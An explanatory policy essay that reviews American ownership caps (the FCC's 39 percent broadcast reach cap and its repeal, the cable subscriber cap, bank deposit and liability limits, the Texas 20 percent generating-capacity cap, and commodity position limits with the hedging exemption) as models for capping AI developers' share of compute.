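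The cap limits an owner's potential audience. The ratings company Nielsen divides the country into local markets. An owner's reach is the number of television households in all the markets where it has a station, divided by the national total. A station in a market with 2 percent of the country's households adds two percentage points, however few people watch it, and a second station in the same market adds nothing. Broadcasters have long complained that this exaggerates their influence. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), a draft of the repeal order, cites their trade association's figure that fewer than a tenth of Americans were watching a broadcast station in any given minute of prime time in 2024. A count of the chips a company owns has a similar weakness, since it includes idle chips.

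### From 25 percent to 39

The first limits restricted how many stations one owner could have. The maximum rose from three in 1941 to five in 1944 and seven in 1954. By 1984 there were so many stations and cable channels that the FCC thought it could do without a limit. It planned to allow 12 stations for six years and then let the rule lapse. A year later it cancelled the expiry date and added a second limit, which barred an owner's stations from reaching more than 25 percent of households, so that an owner could not buy all 12 of its stations in the largest cities.

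In 1996 Congress told the FCC to raise the cap to 35 percent and drop the limit on the number of stations. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2002 that the FCC had not justified keeping the cap at 35 percent, so the agency reconsidered the cap's purpose. It concluded in 2003 that a cap was no longer needed to protect competition or diversity of views, but was still needed to protect local programming. Networks such as CBS own some of the stations that carry their programmes and rely elsewhere on separately owned stations, called affiliates. An affiliate that wants to replace a network programme with a local one has more bargaining power if the network needs it to reach viewers. The FCC chose 45 percent, which would let networks buy more stations but prevent a network's own stations from reaching more people than its affiliates did together.

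Congress thought 45 percent too high and set the cap at 39 percent in a spending law in January 2004. Viacom, which owned CBS, and News Corporation, which owned Fox, had already passed 35 percent through acquisitions and reached roughly 38 or 39 percent by the official count. A return to 35 percent would have forced them to sell stations, whereas a 39 percent cap let them keep all their stations. Congress seems to have based the figure more on these holdings than on any estimate of harm.

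The 2004 law required an owner that exceeded the cap to sell stations within two years, unless it had exceeded the cap only through population growth. The FCC also measured reach only when it granted or transferred a licence, so owners did not have to check their share every month. A cap on a company's share of compute would need a similar provision, because that share can rise when a rival retires old chips. The same law removed the cap from the FCC's regular review of its ownership rules, and the cap stayed at 39 percent for the next 22 years.

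### Counting half of the UHF audience

Television stations broadcast on either VHF (very high frequency) or UHF (ultra high frequency) channels. In the analogue era, UHF signals reached fewer homes. When the FCC introduced the 25 percent cap, it therefore counted only half of the households in a UHF station's market. This roughly corrected for the homes that the signal didn't reach.

Suppose an owner has VHF stations in markets with V percent of the country's households, and only UHF stations in other markets with U percent. Under the 39 percent cap, it had to satisfy

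V + U/2 ≤ 39.

An owner with only UHF stations could reach 78 percent of households and report 39 percent. An owner with VHF stations in markets with 19 percent of households and UHF stations in markets with another 40 percent would also report 39 percent, although it reached 59 percent.

The reason for the discount disappeared on 13 June 2009, when full-power stations completed their switch to digital broadcasting. The FCC has since found that UHF channels are at least as good as VHF channels for digital signals. But the discount remained, and it applied to more stations because many VHF stations moved to UHF channels in the switch. A station that moved counted half as much toward the cap as before, even if it reached as many homes.

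The FCC repealed the discount in August 2016, over the dissents of commissioners Ajit Pai and Michael O'Rielly. For an owner with only UHF stations, this cut the maximum reach from 78 to 39 percent without changing the cap. Pai became chairman after the change of president, and the FCC restored the discount in April 2017. It reasoned that the discount and the cap worked together, so it should not remove the discount without considering whether the cap was still in the public interest. It did not argue that UHF signals were still weaker. A court challenge failed in 2018 because the challengers lacked standing, so the court did not decide whether the FCC was right.

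The FCC had a point, since companies had planned their purchases around the discount and removing it tightened the limit sharply. But the same reasoning would protect almost any outdated exemption that businesses depend on. By 2026 the FCC was using the discount to argue against the cap itself. It said in a draft order that repealing the cap would be no radical departure, because the discount already let owners reach 78 percent of households.

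### Who counts as the owner

The FCC's attribution rules define which interests in a station count towards the cap. An investor with at least 5 percent of the voting shares in a station's owner generally has a countable interest, though the threshold is 20 percent for some passive investors, such as mutual funds. Officers and directors also have countable interests. Each holder of a countable interest must count the station's whole market, even if it has only 6 percent of the votes. When the FCC revised these rules in 1999, it kept an exemption for minority investors in a company with a single majority shareholder.

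It also added an "equity/debt plus" rule for investors who have influence without votes. The rule covers anyone who provides more than a third of a station's capital, as shares or loans, and also supplies much of its programming or owns another outlet in the same market. The state AI laws have no equivalent, because their affiliate rules require control. A similar rule for compute could cover a cloud company that finances a laboratory and also supplies its chips.

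A company can also run a station in which it owns no shares. In a local marketing agreement, the licence holder sells blocks of airtime to another company, which supplies the programmes and sells the advertisements. In a joint sales agreement, the other company sells only the advertising, though the FCC found that many such agreements covered all of a station's advertising time. (Commodity regulators have a similar problem when one trader controls another's positions.)

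A local marketing agreement counts as ownership if it covers more than 15 percent of a station's weekly airtime and the company running the station has another in the same market. The FCC began treating joint sales agreements similarly in 2014. It dropped that policy in 2017, restored it in 2020 after losing in court, and dropped it again in 2021 after the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. These changes would have made it hard for an owner that wanted to comply to plan more than a few years ahead.

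The best-documented dispute concerns WPIX, a New York station owned by Tribune Media. When Nexstar, the country's largest station owner, bought Tribune in 2019, it could not keep WPIX without exceeding the cap, so it sold the station to another broadcaster, Scripps. Mission Broadcasting acquired WPIX in 2020. Mission held the licences of 29 full-power stations, and Nexstar operated or helped to operate all of them, according to Next TV's *FCC Orders Mission To Sell WPIX New York, Fines Nexstar $1.2 Million*. New York was the only one of Mission's markets where Nexstar had no station of its own, so the same-market rule did not apply to WPIX, and the FCC had to show that Nexstar controlled the station in practice.

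In March 2024 the FCC found that it did. WPIX broadcasts on a VHF channel, so the whole New York market counted, which put Nexstar about six points over the cap. TV Technology's *FCC Fines Nexstar, Mission Broadcasting for Station Ownership Violations in WPIX Investigation* reports that the FCC proposed fines of $1,224,790 for Nexstar and $612,395 for Mission. Mission would have to sell WPIX to an independent buyer, or Nexstar could buy it and sell enough other stations to get below 39 percent. Communications Daily (2024) notes that the FCC had never proposed a fine for breaking the national cap until then.

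Nexstar disputed the finding, noting that the FCC had approved the arrangement in 2020. The objection is reasonable, but approving a sale does not settle who will actually run the station afterwards. Mission meanwhile applied to buy a second station, WADL, in another market where Nexstar had none. The WPIX case was still open in March 2026, more than five years after Mission's purchase. The proposed fines were small compared with the value of a station in the country's largest market.

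### Nexstar's purchase of Tegna

In August 2025 Nexstar agreed to buy its rival Tegna for $6.2 billion. The combined company would have 265 stations and reach 80 percent of American households, or 54.5 percent with the UHF discount, which was still far above the cap. These two percentages imply that about 51 percent of households were in markets where the company would have only UHF stations and 29 percent in markets where it would have a VHF station, since 29 + 51/2 = 54.5.

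The FCC's Media Bureau, a staff office, approved the deal on 19 March 2026 without a vote of the commissioners. Its order, *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026), waived the cap because the industry had changed. Networks can now reach viewers through their own streaming services, so they depend less on affiliates, and a larger group of affiliates would have more power to bargain with them. On this view, enforcing the cap would have defeated its purpose. Nexstar also promised more local news, temporary extensions of its existing rates for cable and satellite companies, and the sale of six stations. The bureau stressed that Nexstar would then own less than 15 percent of the country's full-power stations, a measure that gives a station in a small town the same weight as one in Los Angeles.

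The argument about bargaining power is plausible for negotiations with the networks. But Nexstar also negotiates with cable and satellite companies, which pay to carry its stations and pass much of the cost on to subscribers. A cap on reach limits its power over both, and the waiver removed that limit in exchange for promises, some of them temporary.

The approval also illustrates a political danger of waivers, since a company that needs one has an obvious reason to please the officials who can grant it. KIOS's *2 local TV giants merged. Then a court stepped in* (2026) reports that Nexstar took Jimmy Kimmel's talk show off its ABC stations after the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, suggested that Kimmel should go. President Trump later urged approval of the merger and Carr publicly agreed with him, though this does not prove that Nexstar made a bargain with either of them.

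Nexstar completed the purchase within an hour of announcing the approvals. Eight states had filed an antitrust suit the day before, and the satellite company DirecTV had filed its own. On 17 April a federal judge in California ordered Nexstar to keep Tegna as a separate, independently managed competitor while the cases continue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks Nexstar-Tegna deal, throwing $6.2-billion merger into doubt* (2026). He found that Nexstar would own two or three affiliates of the four big networks in 31 local markets, which would help it demand higher fees. The national cap does not measure this local overlap.

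On 9 July, the appeals court in Washington dismissed the challenges to the FCC's approval. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments in Nexstar's appeal against the California order on 17 November. By then 13 states had joined the case, according to *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal* (Jacobson, 2026).

### The repeal of the cap

On 6 August 2026 the FCC voted two to one to abolish the cap, and with it the UHF discount. It will now review each large merger individually. Mondaq's *FCC Eliminates National Television Audience Reach Cap* (2026) explains that opponents will be expected to show harm caused by the particular merger rather than by the general state of the industry. Under the cap, a company above 39 percent had to justify a waiver, so the change moves much of the burden from the company to the merger's opponents.

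It is uncertain whether the FCC had the power to do this. The 2004 law directs the agency to "modify its rules" to set the limit at 39 percent. Congress had used the same words for 35 percent in 1996, and the Washington appeals court had held in 2002 that they left the FCC free to change the number. The court said Congress could put the percentage in the statute itself if it wanted a permanent limit, but in 2004 Congress only replaced 35 with 39 in the old sentence.

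That is the FCC's best argument, but Congress passed the law to reverse an increase that the FCC had just made, and it gave owners above the limit two years to sell. Both decisions would be odd if the agency could abolish the limit whenever it liked. In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2026) argued that only Congress can change the cap. The FCC replied that chairs from both parties had long claimed the authority to do so. However, Jessica Rosenworcel, its Democratic chairwoman in 2024, said in the WPIX case that the agency had to enforce the limit until Congress changed the law.

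The FCC released the final order on 1 October. The order takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the earliest possible date was 30 November. In late November a coalition of media unions and non-profit groups asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend the repeal while it considers their case, according to TV Technology's *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*. Cable and satellite interests brought similar challenges in Washington, according to Jacobson's *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* (2026). As of December 2026, the FCC has abolished the cap, but the courts could still restore it.

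The FCC also plans to loosen its local limits. On 17 December it is due to vote on a proposal that would make the maximum number of stations an owner may have in one market a "baseline", which the FCC could let companies exceed case by case.

### The 30 percent cap on cable subscribers

A related cap on cable companies failed because the FCC could not justify the percentage it chose in court. In 1992 Congress told the agency to limit how many subscribers one cable operator could serve, fearing that a very large operator could make a new channel fail by refusing to carry it. The FCC set the limit at 30 percent, and by 1999 it was counting each operator's share of all subscribers to cable, satellite and similar services.

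It derived the number from the needs of a new channel. The FCC estimated that a channel had to reach about 20 percent of subscribers to survive. It assumed that the channel would win only about half of the subscribers open to it, so 40 percent of the market had to stay open. If the two largest operators had 30 percent each and both refused the channel, the remainder would be

100 − (2 × 30) = 40 percent.

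In *Time Warner Entertainment v. FCC* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the assumption that two operators would refuse together to carry a channel, because the FCC had no real evidence that they would collude. If only one operator refused, a company could have 60 percent of subscribers and still leave 40 percent open to the channel, so the FCC's own reasoning supported a cap twice as high. The court was strict partly because the First Amendment protects cable operators' choice of channels as speech. The government therefore had to show that the danger was real and that the cap did not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court also told the FCC to properly consider competition from satellite television.

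The FCC adopted a 30 percent cap again in 2007, this time with a calculation based on a single operator's refusal to carry a channel. Comcast, the largest cable company, with about a quarter of all subscribers, sued. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2009), the same court found that the agency had still not dealt properly with satellite companies, which by then served about a third of subscribers. A cable operator that refused a popular channel could lose customers to them, so a 30 percent share no longer gave it the power Congress had feared in 1992. The court struck the cap down entirely, and the FCC has not set another.

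The court's 2009 decision rested on the ordinary standard for American agency rules, not on free speech. It found the cap "arbitrary and capricious", and a regulator that capped compute could face the same test. To defend a 20 percent limit, the regulator would have to estimate how much compute a rival needs, explain why a company with 25 percent would endanger that supply, and use current data on the alternatives. Congress gave no such calculation for the 39 percent television cap, which lasted much longer, but courts demand far less explanation from a legislature than from an agency.

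## Caps on bank deposits and on power plants

Two American limits on the size of banks apply only when one company buys another, much as the FCC measured a broadcaster's reach only when it granted or transferred a licence. A bank with 9 percent of the country's deposits may not buy a bank in another state that has 2 percent, but it may grow to 11 percent by attracting customers. In Texas, by contrast, no power company may hold more than 20 percent of a region's generating capacity, even if it built every plant itself.

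### The limit on deposits

The first bank limit came with the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, which made it much easier for banks to merge across state lines. Older laws had kept many banks within one state or region, and the limit was a safeguard against a few banks taking over the whole country. Under the wording reproduced in the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Market Share Cap*, a regulator may not approve an interstate merger if the resulting bank would control more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. The share is

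(deposits of the merged bank and its insured affiliates) / (deposits of all insured institutions in the United States).

"Insured" refers to federal deposit insurance for banks and savings institutions. Credit unions have a separate scheme, so neither figure includes their deposits. The *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956* contains a matching limit for companies that own banks, which stops a group from avoiding the rule by buying through its parent.

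Internal growth is lawful because the limit Congress wrote only forbids a regulator to approve an application, and a bank that gains depositors has no application to file. There are good reasons to limit mergers rather than deposits themselves. A limit on deposits would force a popular bank to turn customers away, or to shrink because its rivals had lost deposits. A merger removes a competitor and already needs approval, so the regulator can check the bank's share of deposits then, without monitoring every bank all year. But if the worry is the power that comes with size, it makes little difference how a bank grew.

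A bank that has grown past 10 percent of US deposits may not buy a healthy bank in another state, however small. The rule therefore restricts the largest banks most, but only when they expand by acquisition.

The 1994 limit also had a gap because it covered purchases of banks but not of savings institutions, which took deposits and made home loans under a separate charter. A savings institution's deposits counted toward the national total and toward the share of any bank that owned the institution, but a bank above 10 percent could still buy one. The limit did not apply when Bank of America bought the mortgage lender Countrywide in 2008, because Countrywide's deposits were in a savings institution. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, closed this gap, and the limit in the U.S. Code's *Regulations governing insured depository institutions* now covers interstate mergers of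 all insured institutions.

### The limit on liabilities

A financial company can also become very large by borrowing from investors instead of depositors. Section 622 of the Dodd-Frank Act therefore added a second limit, which bars a financial company from merging with or taking control of another company if its liabilities afterwards would exceed 10 percent of those of all financial companies. According to UNSW's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Releases Study On Concentration Limits*, the limit was meant to promote financial stability and address the perception that some institutions are too big to fail.

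The law defines a company's "liabilities" as its risk-weighted assets minus its regulatory capital. Risk weighting counts safer assets at less than their full value. For example, a bank with $1 trillion in business loans weighted at 100 percent, $400 billion in home mortgages at 50 percent and $600 billion in US government bonds at zero has $1.2 trillion in risk-weighted assets. If it has $150 billion in capital, its liabilities under section 622 are $1.05 trillion, although it owes about $1.85 trillion.

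If the bank replaced $200 billion of its business loans with government bonds, its counted liabilities would fall to $850 billion, though the bank would be no smaller. Counting bonds this way makes sense in a rule about financial stability, because they are much less likely than business loans to cause losses, but it would make less sense in a rule about economic power.

The denominator is the total for all financial companies at the end of the previous calendar year. It includes banks, savings institutions, the companies that own them and any other financial firm that the Federal Reserve supervises under the same act. It includes only the American operations of foreign banks and excludes most hedge funds. If some banks lost lending business to hedge funds, the total would shrink, and a bank that kept all its lending would have a larger share without having grown.

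Section 622 covers the purchase of any kind of company. Only this limit could stop a bank from buying a stockbroker that had no deposits. The Federal Reserve can consent in writing to a purchase that increases liabilities by a trivial amount, a purchase of a failing bank, or a purchase that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) assists.

### First Republic and the failing-bank exemption

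The deposit limit has a similar exemption for failing banks, which allowed JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank, to buy First Republic, a Californian bank, in 2023. First Republic's customers withdrew about $100 billion in the first three months of that year. Regulators closed the bank on 1 May and sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same day.

JPMorgan then held about $2 trillion of the roughly $17 trillion in American deposits. It took on another $92 billion from First Republic, which raised its share from about 11.8 to 12.3 percent. With a share that large, it could not have bought a healthy Californian bank of any size. About $30 billion of the new deposits was rescue money that large banks, including JPMorgan itself, had placed with First Republic in March. Without that money, JPMorgan's share would have risen by about 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.5.

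The main argument for the exemption is that a failed bank must be sold quickly. Its customers need their money on Monday morning, so the FDIC often has only a weekend to find a buyer. The FDIC must normally choose the bid that costs its insurance fund least. If the largest banks could not bid, it would have fewer offers and might have to accept a worse one. Other banks would then pay the difference through their insurance premiums. Even with JPMorgan's bid, the FDIC estimated the fund's loss at about $13 billion.

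The objection to this exemption is that it makes the largest banks larger in a crisis. A bank that would stay below 10 percent doesn't need it, so it benefits only banks already near or above the limit. These banks can also often pay the most, because a very large bank can absorb a sudden purchase more easily. Each rescue may be the cheapest choice at the time, but a series of them steadily concentrates the industry.

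The exemption is also permanent for the buyer. JPMorgan did not have to return to its earlier share, whereas the 2004 television law gave most owners above the cap two years to sell stations. Congress could still allow emergency sales but require the buyer to sell an equal amount of deposits within a few years. It could also let the FDIC accept a slightly more expensive bid from a smaller bank.

In 2024 JPMorgan held about 12 percent of domestic deposits, Bank of America about 11 percent and Wells Fargo about 8 percent. The first two were above the 10 percent limit that Congress set in 1994.

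### What counts as generating capacity in Texas

Texas adopted its cap in 1999, as it prepared to let customers choose their electricity supplier. Under section 39.154 of the Texas Utilities Code, a power generation company may not "own and control" more than 20 percent of the capacity located in a power region or able to deliver electricity to it. The main region is the grid of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves about 90 percent of the state's demand.

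The law adds together the capacity of a company and its affiliates, counting all "potentially marketable" capacity, including plants due to start operating within 12 months. The Public Utility Commission of Texas set out how to calculate this in an August 2000 order, *Substantive Rules. Chapter 25. Electric*. The commission had first proposed to exclude several kinds of plant, but it dropped most of those exclusions.

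| Capacity | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plants of 1 megawatt (MW) or less | Excluded | They were an insignificant part of the total, and leaving them out simplified the calculation |
| Larger plants that supply only their owner | Included | The owner could start selling the power |
| Plants due to close within a year | Included | Plans change, and owners could manipulate them |
| Plants that must run to keep the grid stable | Included | They limit other companies' ability to raise prices |
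| Plants in other regions | Included up to the capacity of the connecting lines | They can supply the region |

The established utilities wanted the total to be as large as possible, since that made their own shares smaller. In a region with 100,000 MW, of which factories use 10,000 MW from their own plants, a company with 19,000 MW has 19 percent if those plants count and 21.1 percent if they do not. Industrial customers argued that power not for sale could not affect the market. The utility Entergy countered with the example of an aluminium company that had decided to sell its electricity because that looked more profitable than making aluminium. The commission sided with the utilities.

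The cap also needs a way to rate each plant. A conventional plant counts at the output it can sustain in summer, but a wind or solar farm counts at what it actually contributed during the latest peak season. A large wind farm that produces little when demand is highest therefore adds little to its owner's total.

### Reductions that apply only to the owner's share

Two exemptions reduced the capacity counted as a company's own without reducing the regional total. The first applied to capacity sold at auction. When competition began, the old utilities had to auction the right to use at least 15 percent of their Texas capacity, for periods of one month to four years. The utility kept the plant, but the buyer decided when it ran, within its technical limits. Capacity sold this way did not count towards the utility's share. Auctions could be compulsory for no more than five years, but a company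 may still hold voluntary ones to comply with the cap.

The other exemption covered certain older plants in areas with poor air quality, if the owner had committed to meeting new emission rules. It applied only to a company whose affiliated utility held more than 27 percent of the region's capacity at the start of 1999. This apparently described TXU, then the largest power company in Texas.

Together, these reductions could be large. Imagine a company with 28,000 MW in a region of 100,000 MW. It auctions 15 percent of its capacity, or 4,200 MW, and has another 4,000 MW in exempt older plants. Its counted capacity is

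28,000 − 4,200 − 4,000 = 19,800 MW,

so a company that owns 28 percent of the region's capacity reports 19.8 percent. If the older plants also came out of the total, its share would be 19,800 / 96,000, or 20.6 percent, and it would exceed the cap.

Consumer advocates and industrial customers wanted the commission to remove the older plants from both the owner's figure and the total, because otherwise all the companies' shares would add up to less than 100 percent. The utilities answered that the law mentioned only the owner's figure, and that legislators meant to reward companies for cutting pollution. The commission kept the plants in the total but accepted a compromise from TXU, which promised not to buy more plants if the stricter calculation would put it above 20 percent.

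The words "own and control" could create a larger gap. On a literal reading, a plant that one company owns and an unrelated company controls counts towards neither company's share. The commission does require owners to report such plants and name whoever controls them. A 2007 bill in the Texas Legislature would have covered any capacity that a company owned or controlled, but the current law still has the older wording.

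### What happens to a company over the line

If the commission finds that a company's share is above 20 percent, it must order the company to submit within 60 days a plan for reducing that share. The company can propose to sell plants, exchange them for plants in another region, auction the right to use them or sell that right to an unrelated company for at least four years. The law also allows "any reasonable method".

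The commission may approve, change or reject the plan, but its changes may not require the sale of plants. While no plan is in force, the commission can order the company to auction the use of any capacity above the limit. Justia's *Market Power Mitigation Plans* shows that the state's rule on these plans was still in force in March 2025.

The Texas cap is stricter than the bank limits because it also applies to growth through construction, but its remedy is mild. A company can keep every plant if it sells others the right to use some of them. This is probably easier to defend politically than forcing it to sell plants, and it still reduces the company's influence over prices. However, someone has to check that the buyers are independent of the company.

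The cap is also the main test for mergers. Two power companies need the commission's approval if they would together have more than 10 percent of regional capacity. Before the Texas Legislature changed the rule in 2019, they needed approval if they would together sell more than 1 percent of the region's electricity. The commission must approve a merger unless it would break the 20 percent cap, and the merger takes effect if the commission has not decided within 120 days.

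### How close the largest owners are

The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Biennial Agency Report* (2025) put capacity in the ERCOT region at about 103,600 MW, which would make the cap roughly 20,700 MW. Vistra, the largest owner, has between 18,000 and 19,000 MW there, or about 18 percent. These figures are approximate because the legal calculation has its own rules for ratings and imports.

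Vistra has been close to the limit before. When it tried to buy its rival Dynegy, the commission's staff wanted the two companies to sell at least 1,281 MW first, according to RTO Insider's *Vistra Balks at Divesting 1,281 MW in Dynegy Merger*. RTO Insider's *Texas PUC Conditionally Approves Vistra-Dynegy Merger* reports that the commissioners approved the deal with conditions but did not require that sale.

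In January 2026 Vistra agreed to buy ten more gas plants with a total capacity of 5,500 MW, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vistra Buying US Gas-Power Fleet for $4 Billion to Deepen AI Bet* (2026). Some are in Texas and the rest are in the north-eastern United States. By the figures above, Vistra had room under the cap for about 2,200 MW more in Texas.

Some Texas legislators tried to raise the cap to 25 percent with a bill in 2021 and another in 2023 (LegiScan, *TX HB3054*), but neither changed the law. The 2026 text in Counsel Stack's *Limitation of Ownership of Installed Capacity* still sets the cap at 20 percent.

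### A merger that passed the cap but still threatened prices

Constellation's $26.6 billion purchase of Calpine was a recent test of the cap. A state administrative judge found that the combined company would stay below 20 percent, according to MLex's *Proposed Texas order on Constellation-Calpine deal would clear deal in state* (2025). The Texas commission approved the deal in June 2025 (Camacho, *Texas signs off on proposed Constellation-Calpine merger*, 2025).

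In December the federal government and Texas nevertheless sued to stop it, and settled on condition that the companies sell some plants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that Constellation would control just over 12 percent of ERCOT's capacity but more than 20 percent of its natural gas units, which set the market price most of the time.

ERCOT buys electricity through auctions. It accepts the cheapest offers first until it has met demand, then pays every plant it accepted the price of the last offer. A company with many plants can sometimes gain by keeping one of them out of the auction.

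Suppose a company has 2,000 MW of cheap nuclear power and a 500 MW gas plant that costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run. With the gas plant in the auction, the price is $45. If the company withholds the gas plant, ERCOT has to accept a more expensive plant and the price rises to $55. The company loses $2,500 an hour in profit on the gas plant but earns an extra $20,000 an hour on its nuclear power.

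A cap on total capacity would not detect this, because it treats a nuclear plant and a gas plant of the same size alike. The settlement required Constellation to sell a 557 MW gas plant near Houston and a minority stake in another. Together these make up less than 5 percent of the roughly 14,000 MW the two companies had in ERCOT, but both plants are the kind that sets prices.

A cap on AI compute may have a similar weakness. A developer with 12 percent of all chips could have half of the newest ones, or the only cluster large enough for a certain training run. A regulator could add a second test for the scarcest type of compute, much as the Department of Justice looked separately at gas plants.

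### Applying the two models to compute

A bank-style limit on acquisitions would do little to restrain AI developers, because they grow mainly by buying and renting chips. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used more than 10 percent of the world's compute. A limit modelled on Riegle-Neal would stop either from buying Anthropic but not from ordering another million chips. To prevent that, the law would have to treat large chip orders and rental contracts as acquisitions. This would be close to a cap on holdings, but the regulator would still have to check a company only when it signed a large contract.

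The Texas model fits compute better. Data centres, like power plants, are large physical installations with a rated capacity, and they take long enough to build that a regulator can count those due to open within a year. As with factories' own power plants, a cap that counted only chips in commercial use would be easy to avoid, because a company could use all its chips internally and rent them to customers later, or the reverse.

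However, copying the phrase "own and control" would be a serious mistake, because laboratories rent many of their chips. Under the Texas wording, read literally, chips that a cloud company owns and a laboratory controls could count towards neither company. The wording of the failed 2007 bill would cover both companies.

Location matters much less for compute than for electricity. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, can import only about 1,200 MW from neighbouring grids, while its peak demand exceeds 85,000 MW, so outside plants can do little to weaken a dominant company there. But a laboratory in Texas can train a model on chips in Norway or Malaysia. If the United States capped each developer's share of American compute, a developer at the limit could rent more abroad. Counting the compute each developer used worldwide would prevent this, but the United States would then need reliable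 figures for chips in every other country.

Remote access also makes the mild Texas remedy more practical. A developer above a cap could auction the use of its chips over the limit for a year or more, and buyers anywhere could run work on them without moving hardware. The buyers would have to be unrelated to the developer and free to choose their own work, or the auction would change little.

A failing AI company would also be easier to divide than a failing bank. If it owned its chips, an administrator could rent them out while selling them in lots to several buyers. Customers who relied on its models would need continued service, but one rival would not have to take all the hardware to provide it. So the case for letting the largest developer exceed a cap in an emergency is weaker than it was for JPMorgan.

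A late remedy is less effective for compute than for electricity. A power company that gives up its extra plants can no longer use them to influence prices, but a developer that exceeds a cap for six months can train a model in that time and keep it after giving up the chips. If a regulator allowed 180 days to review a plan, as Texas does, training might finish before the regulator acted.

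## Limits on commodity positions and the exemption for hedging

Greg Jensen compared a compute cap to position limits, which restrict how many contracts one trader may hold in a commodity such as wheat. A trader may exceed these limits to protect a business against price changes, whereas the caps on deposits and power plants mostly ignore what a company uses its assets for. Position limits are therefore the closest precedent for a compute cap that exempts safety research.

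A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a fixed amount of a commodity at a set price on a later date. A Chicago wheat contract covers 5,000 bushels. Most traders never deliver or receive any wheat, because they make the opposite trade before the contract expires and keep or pay the difference in price.

Federal law has provided for limits on commodity positions since the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) now enforces them. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Whether To Eliminate the Bona Fide Hedge Exemption* (2009) explains that the act targets speculation heavy enough to cause "sudden or unreasonable fluctuations or unwarranted changes" in prices. Limits also make manipulation harder. If one trader holds contracts to receive 30 million bushels of wheat this month and the warehouses contain only 10 million, sellers who cannot find wheat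 must pay that trader's price to get out of their contracts. The limits are therefore tightest in the month of delivery.

### The same trade with two purposes

In spring, a farmer who expects to harvest 50,000 bushels of wheat sells ten futures contracts at $6 a bushel. A speculator who expects the price to fall does the same. The table shows their results at harvest, assuming the futures price and the local price of wheat end up equal.

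| Price at harvest | Value of the farmer's crop | Gain or loss on ten contracts | Farmer's total | Speculator's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $250,000 | +$50,000 | $300,000 | +$50,000 |
| $6 | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $0 |
| $7 | $350,000 | −$50,000 | $300,000 | −$50,000 |

The farmer gets $300,000 whatever happens, while the speculator is betting. Yet the exchange's records show two identical sales.

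Neither trader is near a limit, but the same comparison applies to large traders. A grain company with 40 million bushels of wheat in storage could sell 8,000 contracts to protect their value, and a hedge fund could sell 8,000 because it expects prices to fall. In 2009 the standard limit for Chicago wheat was 6,500 contracts. The fund could not have sold more than that, but the same limit would have left 7.5 million of the grain company's bushels unprotected. The law lets the company sell all 8,000, and an inspector can check its claim by measuring the wheat it has in storage.

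### What counts as genuine hedging

The act exempts "bona fide" (genuine) hedging and leaves the CFTC to define it. *Little News is Good News* (2026), from the trade association FIA, lists the three conditions in the current definition. The position must be a temporary substitute for a transaction in the physical commodity. It must be an economically appropriate way to reduce a business's price risks. Those risks must come from possible changes in the value of what the business owns, owes, produces or supplies.

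The CFTC also keeps a list of approved hedges. Until 2020 it had six entries:

- a commodity that the trader owns or has agreed to buy at a fixed price
- a commodity that it has agreed to sell at a fixed price
- matching purchases and sales whose prices are still open
- a crop or other product that it expects to produce and has not yet sold
- supplies that it will need and has not yet bought
- a related commodity, as when a farmer hedges sorghum with corn futures

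An auditor can count stored grain and read a signed contract, but next year's harvest is an estimate, and a trader who wants a larger position has a reason to overestimate it.

A trader with accurate figures can still overstate its need to hedge by leaving out offsetting positions. A merchant with 20 million bushels of wheat in storage and a contract to sell 20 million at a fixed price has almost no price risk overall. If it counted only the stored wheat, it could sell 4,000 futures contracts and call them a hedge, but they would be a bet on falling prices. The CFTC therefore expects most traders to hedge their net risk. A trader may count purchases and sales separately only if it has done so consistently and is not trying to evade the limits.

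### How a pension fund's bet became a dealer's hedge

The older definition required only that a hedge "normally" substitute for a physical transaction. That wording allowed a much broader exemption in 1991.

A large commodity firm wanted to sell a pension fund a swap, a private contract to exchange payments, based on an index of commodity prices that included wheat, corn and soybeans. The firm would pay the fund if the index rose and receive payment if it fell. To offset this risk, the firm planned to buy futures in the same commodities, but it needed more contracts than the limits allowed. CFTC staff let it treat the futures as a hedge.

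Suppose the limit was 6,500 wheat contracts and the fund wanted to gain or lose as much as the owner of 10,000. The fund could not buy that many itself, because it had no wheat business to protect. Under the swap, the dealer would owe the fund $50 million if wheat rose by a dollar a bushel, so it would buy 10,000 contracts, which would gain the same amount. The futures offset a real risk, but the dealer faced that risk only because it had sold the fund a bet on wheat prices. The dealer therefore bought the 10,000 contracts that the limit would have stopped the fund from buying.

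The staff attached conditions to this exemption and later, similar ones. The futures had to offset a specific price risk, could not be worth more than that risk, and could not be held into the delivery month. These conditions prevented a dealer from adding its own bets and reduced the danger of manipulation, but they did not limit the customer's bet.

In 2006 the staff also let two investment funds exceed the limits, although it had concluded that their futures were not hedges. The funds had promised investors that they would follow a commodity index, but they had no swaps to hedge. The staff acted through "no-action letters", in which officials say they will not recommend enforcement. The funds had to invest passively, without borrowed money, and leave each contract before its delivery month.

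By then dealers and other nontraditional hedgers accounted for a large share of the purchases in several major markets. A 2008 staff report called dealers' futures trades "an amalgam of hedging and speculation by their clients". It recommended an exemption that would take account of who a dealer's customers were. The dealer would have to report large customers that were not commercial hedgers, or certify that none of them exceeded the limits. When the CFTC asked for comments in 2009, it also raised the problem that a dealer's customer might be another dealer, whose own customers the first dealer did not know.

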